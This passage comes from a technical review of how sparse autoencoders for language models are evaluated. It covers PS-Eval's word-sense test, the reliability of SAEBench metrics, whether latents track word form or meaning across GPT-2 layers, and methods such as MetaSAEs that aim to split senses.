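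Two of the metrics on which ReLU lost, SCR and TPP, are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether SAEBench scores are stable, whether they improve during training and whether they match the ground truth on synthetic data with known features. SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. When the test switched off 50 or more latents, TPP scores fell during training. Without these two metrics, ReLU still loses on reconstruction, absorption and RAVEL, and Matryoshka still leads on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. The most reliable metric in Chanin's audit was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of SAEBench's original five.

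Chanin also trained four slightly different versions of Matryoshka, each with three random seeds. On several metrics, a different version won with each seed. Only 7 of 34 measurements reliably showed differences between the versions beyond chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. The audit didn't include PS-Eval. The 22-point gap in accuracy between ReLU and JumpReLU is probably too large to be due to seeds, but seeds might explain the gap of less than 5 points between ReLU and TopK with *k* = 384, although Minegishi and colleagues did use three seeds.

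Mencattini and colleagues tested nine SAEBench scores on TopK and ReLU SAEs for Gemma. They took pairs in which one SAE was at least as good as the other on both L0 and MSE and better on one, and reasoned that the better SAE should be more polysemantic. A perfect measure of polysemanticity would never disagree with this prediction, and a random one would disagree half the time. Automated interpretability, in which a language model describes a latent and then predicts which texts activate it, disagreed in 89% of the TopK pairs. Sparse probing disagreed in the fewest TopK pairs, 35%, but in 71% of the ReLU pairs.

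I wouldn't read much into these percentages, because the theorem is about the best possible SAEs, not any two trained ones.

A trained SAE with more latents can be better on L0, MSE and polysemanticity at once. Karvonen and colleagues found that reconstruction and automated interpretability generally improve with width, so differences in width may explain much of the 89%. Mencattini and colleagues suggest that a good measure may need data with controlled meanings, which PS-Eval has, but they didn't test PS-Eval.

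### Top latents compared with the rest

PS-Eval judges an SAE entirely by its top latents, which may not be typical. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that an SAE's latents should together form a set of basic units for explaining a model. This requires that each latent has one meaning, that no latents are duplicated or unused, that the latents cover all the model's concepts, and that few are active on each token. Most evaluations give every latent equal weight, but Zhang and Wang group latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on a token.

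To test for single meanings, they had a language model describe each latent from examples. A language model then used the description to rank three new examples by how strongly they activate the latent. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the ranking was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small on average but varies by design:

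| | Most dominant quarter | Other latents |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 60.5% | 61.6% |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 57.6% |

TopK is ahead of ReLU among the less dominant latents but slightly behind among the most dominant. ReLU could therefore score higher on a benchmark that uses only the top latents, even if most TopK latents were better. This is only a possible explanation for the PS-Eval result, since the differences are small, these SAEs also vary in L0, and a latent's average dominance doesn't determine whether it is the top latent on a particular token.

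Zhang and Wang found that sparser SAEs tend to have more dominant latents. For GPT-2 small, this held in 17 of 18 combinations of width and design. This tendency might explain why TopK's top latents changed less often with meaning as *k* fell. A few strong latents could have stayed on top in every context. *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* similarly links greater sparsity to several faults, including absorption and the splitting of one feature across several latents.

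Dominant latents are also more likely to have near-duplicates, other latents with almost the same direction. In one TopK SAE, Zhang and Wang found a latent for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose". They were rarely active on the same token, but adding either direction to the model's activations raised the model's score for the same next word, "aim", by a similar amount.

If the top latent switches between near-duplicates like these, recall falls and specificity rises. The top latent of the TopK SAE with *k* = 384 changed in 38% of same-meaning pairs, so some of its 73% specificity probably comes from changes unrelated to the word's meaning.

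## Whether the latents track meaning or word form, and in which layers

PS-Eval records only whether two top latents match, so its scores don't show what those latents represent. Minegishi and colleagues examined three words to check whether the top latents represent the words' senses. The evidence is strong for "space" but weak for "ball", where one of the latents seems to track spelling.

### What the top latents promote

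The check uses the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020. A language model predicts the next token by multiplying its final activation vector by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from earlier in the model. Minegishi and colleagues apply it to the direction $d_i$ of the top latent, multiplied by the latent's activation:

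$$\text{logits} = W_U\, f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the latent would promote most if its direction reached the output unchanged:

| Word and context | Five highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| *space*, astronauts | flight, plane, shuttle, gravity, craft |
| *space*, between teeth | Layout, occupied, spaces, vacated, space |
| *save*, time | Save, ulative, luc, Saving, entary |
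| *save*, photographs in a drawer | eLL, Cache, TOR, Marcos, Sanctuary |
| *ball*, a dance that is emptying out | oons, istics, oon, antine, park |
| *ball*, rolling into a pocket | handler, player, ball, wright, hand |

The two lists for "space" fit its two senses, although "shuttle" also comes sixth in the second list. Minegishi and colleagues cite "park" as the evidence for the dance sense of "ball". But "park" completes "ballpark", just as the tokens above it complete "balloons", "ballistics", "balloon" and "Ballantine". This latent probably promotes the endings of words that start with "ball" rather than words about dancing. PS-Eval still counts the pair as a true negative.

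The explanation for "save" is also doubtful. Minegishi and colleagues read "Cache" as a sign of saving computer data, but the sentence is about putting family photographs in a drawer.

They also gave GPT-4 the two lists for "space", and it answered that the word had different meanings. This was a single example with no same-meaning pair for comparison, so GPT-4 might have given the same answer for any two lists that differ.

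### Why the distance comparison needs a control

Their other evidence is the cosine distance mentioned earlier, which uses all the latents. They calculated it for the two activation vectors in each different-meaning pair and for the two SAE codes, meaning the full lists $f(x)$:

$$\text{distance}(u, v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. With an expansion ratio of 128, the codes were further apart than the activation vectors. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 distinguishes the meanings poorly and that the SAE separates them.

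This doesn't follow, because the codes may be further apart than the activations for any two inputs. A language model's activation vectors often share a large common component, which keeps the cosine distances between them small. The SAE's encoder first subtracts a learned offset, which can remove much of that component. For example, the invented vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine distance of about 0.01. Subtracting (9, 0, 0) from both raises it to 0.5 without changing the difference between them. Near-duplicate latents can also increase the distance. If one prompt activates only one latent and the other activates only its near-duplicate, the codes are perpendicular even when the two reconstructions are almost identical.

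Adding the missing same-meaning pairs as a control would let one check whether the SAE makes senses easier to tell apart. If it does, the distances for same-meaning and different-meaning pairs should overlap less in the codes than in the activation vectors. The SAE can't add information about the sense, since it computes the code from the activation vector alone.

### Separating word form from meaning

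The two sentences of a PS-Eval pair always share a word, so PS-Eval can't measure how much of the similarity comes from the word itself. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, add pairs with different words:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (lender) twice | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (of a river) |
| Different words | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

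One study used 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a corpus in which human annotators marked the WordNet sense of each word, and chose two distant senses for each. It ran the sentences through nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters and recorded neuron activations at the target word in the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the part of a layer that processes each token separately. In all nine models, activations were more similar for one word used in two senses than for two words with the same meaning.

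Their lexical contribution ratio compares these two cases. If $S$ is the average cosine similarity for each kind of pair, then

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{S_{\text{same word only}} - S_{\text{same meaning only}}}{S_{\text{both same}} - S_{\text{neither same}}}$$

If sharing a word adds $w$ to the similarity and sharing a meaning independently adds $m$, the ratio is $(w-m)/(w+m)$, which is 1 if only the word matters and 0 if both matter equally. At layer 4 of GPT-2 it is 0.446, so the word accounts for about 72% of the added similarity and the meaning for 28%. This may understate meaning somewhat, because synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. The independence assumption is also less secure for the largest model, Llama 2 70B. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the interaction between the two factors is below 0.04 in every model, but the numerator for Llama 2 70B is only 0.041, so the interaction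 could be almost as large.

### Sense-blind latents

To apply this to SAEs, Ait Hou and Hwa compared each latent's activations on sentences with sense A and sense B of a word:

$$d = \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average activations and $\sigma$ is the pooled standard deviation. A latent counts as active for a word if it fires on more than 30% of the sentences for either sense. It is sense-blind if it fires for both senses and $d$ is below 0.5. For example, a latent with averages of 4.0 and 4.6 and a standard deviation of 2 has $d = 0.3$.

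In a GPT-2 SAE with about 32,000 latents, 18% to 32% of the active latents were sense-blind, depending on the layer. The range was 22% to 33% in a GPT-2 SAE with four times as many latents, and 19% to 36% for Pythia-410M. Greater width didn't reduce the share of sense-blind latents, though PS-Eval accuracy mostly rose with width. The two results are compatible, since the smaller GPT-2 SAE already has an expansion ratio of about 43, and most of the PS-Eval gains came at lower ratios.

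These percentages don't mean that the other latents separate senses. Ait Hou and Hwa call a neuron sense-selective only if $d$ is above 2, which leaves a wide range between 0.5 and 2. The estimates are also noisy. With about ten sentences per sense, a latent that doesn't distinguish the senses at all would exceed 0.5 by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

Another difficulty is that GPT-2 uses only the text before the target word as context. If the clue to the meaning comes later in the sentence, no latent could respond to the sense, however good the SAE. BERT uses context on both sides, and its lexical ratio at layer 8 is 0.275, compared with 0.447 for GPT-2, as expected if the missing context matters. However, Ait Hou and Hwa found no significant correlation between the ratio and the word's position. PS-Eval avoids the problem of missing context by repeating the target word after the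 whole sentence.

Their main example is latent 5132 in the smaller GPT-2 SAE, at layer 8. It was sense-blind for 232 different words, including "foot", "church", "dance" and "cell". Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, describes it as responding to intensifying adjectives and adverbs, but it was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa say that it encodes lexical form, which seems unlikely because a latent active on nearly half of all inputs gives almost no information about which word is present. It probably represents something much more general. The sense-blind percentages therefore include both latents that detect particular words and latents that have little to do with the word.

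### What a shared top latent means for PS-Eval

Ait Hou and Hwa argue that a shared word form isn't superposition. A neuron that is active for both senses of "bank" may represent one feature, the word itself, so calling it polysemantic would be a mistake.

They support this by searching, without sense labels, for neurons that respond consistently to one word and differently to others. In GPT-2, 67.3% of the neurons they found were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective. They also examined neurons that a standard metric flags as polysemantic. About 57% of the input pairs that activated such a neuron shared a word, although this figure applies only to inputs with polysemous words.

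The argument weakens PS-Eval's premise that polysemous words naturally lead to polysemantic activations. If a general "space" latent is the strongest in both prompts, as in the earlier example, it produces a false positive even though it is monosemantic. The shared phrase at the end of both prompts makes this more likely. The public GPT-2 SAE has matching top latents in 62% of different-meaning pairs, so the strongest latent often doesn't reveal which sense of a word the model is using. This is a limitation for anyone trying to identify the sense, but it doesn't show that those latents are polysemantic.

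Weaker latents may reveal a word's sense, and so may combinations of units that are uninformative one at a time. Ait Hou and Hwa trained a simple classifier on GPT-2's MLP neurons for each of 20 nouns. It identified the sense 88.3% of the time with all the neurons and 83.6% with only those they class as sense-blind. The second result is hard to reconcile with another of their tests, where sense-blind neurons gave an accuracy of 41.9%, near chance. Until someone explains the difference, it is unclear how much information about meaning these neurons carry as a group.

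### Depth

Minegishi and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of GPT-2 small and found that specificity rises from about layer 6, while MSE and L0 get worse over the same layers. They conclude that the model separates the senses of a word gradually, in its deeper layers, and that the usual metrics don't detect this.

Specificity also rises when top latents are merely unstable, which is why a random top latent gets a nearly perfect score. The results for the ReLU SAEs at layers 4 and 6 allow a check:

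| | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Top latent changes, different-meaning pairs | 53% | 65% |
| Top latent changes, same-meaning pairs | 10% | 19% |
| Accuracy | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Top latents change more often at layer 6 in both kinds of pair, so most of the 12-point gain in specificity is probably due to instability. The gain in accuracy is about 15 pairs out of 1,112. In the separate results by width, layer 6 does slightly worse than layer 4 at the same expansion ratio. The rise in MSE isn't strong evidence about the usual metrics either, because activation vectors tend to get longer in deeper layers, and longer vectors give larger squared errors.

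The work of Ait Hou and Hwa offers better evidence that meaning becomes more prominent with depth:

| GPT-2 layer (counting from 0) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical contribution ratio | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Sense-blind latents, smaller SAE | 32% | 29% | 24% | 18% | 29% |
| Sense-blind latents, larger SAE | 33% | 31% | 26% | 22% | 26% |

The lexical ratio falls steeply in the first few layers, stays fairly level in the middle and falls again at the end, reaching its lowest value in the final layer. The share of sense-blind latents is lowest at layer 8 and then rises.

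*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) also reports a peak in the middle layers. The study measured the cosine distance between a word's activation vectors in two meanings, such as "bank" for money and "bank" of a river. For 167 such pairs in GPT-2 small, the average distance was 0.069 in the early layers, 0.215 in the middle layers and 0.167 in the late layers. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B showed the same rise and partial fall. The next-token predictions, read with the logit lens, kept diverging to the end, so the late vectors still differ in ways that affect the output.

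The late fall may have little to do with word senses. Ait Hou and Hwa found that similarity recovers in the final layers for all four kinds of pair, including pairs of unrelated words. Scott and colleagues didn't correct for such general changes, although they argue that doing so would make the middle-layer peak larger.

Some of Scott and colleagues' sentence pairs also can't show a difference in sense, such as "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" in the GPT-2 set. The text up to "pen" is identical, so GPT-2 produces the same vector for "pen" in both. In other pairs, the words before the ambiguous word differ in topic as well as in the sense they imply. As a control, Scott and colleagues compared reordered sentences, such as a cat chasing a mouse and a mouse chasing a cat. In Llama's middle layers, the distance was 0.223 for these and 0.546 for the ambiguous words. Word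 order therefore can't be the whole explanation for the larger distance, but topic still could be.

Together, the two studies suggest that the default layer 4 is an early layer to look for senses in. They don't confirm that separation keeps improving through the whole model, which the specificity scores might suggest.

### Attention output

Minegishi and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on layer 4's attention output, MLP output, and overall output (the residual stream). The attention SAE had much higher specificity than the others but lower F1. They take the high specificity as evidence that attention helps distinguish the meanings of a word.

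The attention SAE has higher specificity but lower F1, which, with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, is possible only if its recall is lower. Its top latents therefore change more often in same-meaning pairs too. One would expect this if the latents follow the surrounding text in general, since two sentences that use "space" in the same sense still contain different words.

Attention must help distinguish senses because it is the only part of GPT-2 that moves information between tokens. Without it, the vector for "space" couldn't depend on the earlier sentence. It is still unclear whether attention's output separates meaning from word form any better than the rest of the layer. Ait Hou and Hwa found the same ordering of the four kinds of pair in attention outputs as in MLP neurons, with similar lexical ratios in the early layers.

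### Attempts to improve separation

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) adds a bias vector to the SAE for each token in the vocabulary. This vector supplies a basic reconstruction of the token, so the latents can specialise in what the context adds. A latent that only detects the word "space" would become largely redundant. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) attributes SAEs' tendency to learn surface features to the training objective, which rewards an SAE for reproducing each individual token's vector.

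Ait Hou and Hwa tried removing word form from the activations. For 62 words, they subtracted the average activation of each word's synonyms from the word's own average and found the main directions among these differences. Removing 20 of these directions from GPT-2's 3,072-dimensional MLP activations lowered the lexical ratio from 0.65 to 0.41. When they removed 50, synonyms became more similar than two uses of the same word with different meanings. However, they report that same-word similarity rose and synonym similarity fell, which would widen the gap instead of closing it, so at least some of the reported signs must be wrong.

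Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, changes the SAE's loss. A second, much smaller SAE learns to reconstruct the latent directions of the main one. If it can rebuild a direction easily, that direction is probably a blend of components that other latents share. The main SAE therefore pays a penalty for each such latent:

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i\rVert^2}{s^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat{d}_i$ is the small SAE's reconstruction of direction $d_i$, and $s$ sets how quickly the penalty fades as the error grows. Training alternates between the two SAEs, so the main one keeps moving towards directions that the small one can't yet reconstruct.

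In GPT-2 large, an ordinary SAE had one latent for "too" in both "too hot" and "me too". The penalised SAE had one for each sense. Levinson tested the written descriptions of these latents by having a language model use the descriptions to tell real examples from altered ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The description of the original latent scored 0.727, that of the "too hot" latent 0.681 and that of the "me too" latent only 0.174, so the evidence for the "me too" sense is weak.

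The split isn't clean either, because the two new latents are sometimes active on the same token. Their correlations with the original latent are 0.710 and 0.799. The squares of these correlations add up to 1.14, but they could add up to at most 1 if the two latents were never active together. The same calculation for "cookies" in Gemma 2 9B gives 1.31 for the food latent and the more strongly correlated of two web latents, although Levinson describes this as a clean split between food and web browsing.

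Across all latents in GPT-2 large, interpretability improved slightly, with the average description score rising from 0.230 to 0.248, but the squared reconstruction error, one of the usual metrics, grew by 9.3%. Levinson picked the word examples from latents that looked like candidates for splitting, so they don't show how often the method separates senses.

### Comparing whole distributions

Fereidouni and colleagues ask more generally whether SAEs separate concepts better than the models they come from. They applied the separability score described earlier to Gemma 2 2B and to an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using five labelled datasets. Besides the news topics, the results for Gemma were:

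| | Model's neurons | SAE, about 16,000 latents | SAE, about 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| DBpedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |

The DeepSeek SAE also scored higher than its model on every dataset, for instance 0.698 against 0.325 on named entities. At a fixed width, sparser SAEs for Gemma scored higher. Rarely active latents get inflated scores, which may explain part of this.

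A cruder measure avoids that problem. Fereidouni and colleagues took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept and counted the units common to all the concepts. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% among Gemma's neurons and 18% among the latents of the smaller SAE. Some reduction is expected because 80 units are a much smaller fraction of an SAE, but considerable overlap remained.

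None of the datasets labels word senses. Part-of-speech labels come closest, since they distinguish "book" the noun from "book" the verb, but they wouldn't separate the two meanings of "space" in PS-Eval.

Fereidouni and colleagues also tested whether the separation helps remove a concept from the model's predictions. Their method reduces each activation according to the estimated probability that it came from the unwanted concept. On named entities, applying it to Gemma's neurons lowered accuracy on the target concept by 8 percentage points more than on the other concepts. With a 65,000-latent SAE, the difference was 51 points. The SAEs gave more selective removal in 38 of 40 Gemma comparisons. This advantage depended on using the strength of each activation, since the SAEs did better in only 19 of 40 when Fereidouni and colleagues switched the relevant units off completely.
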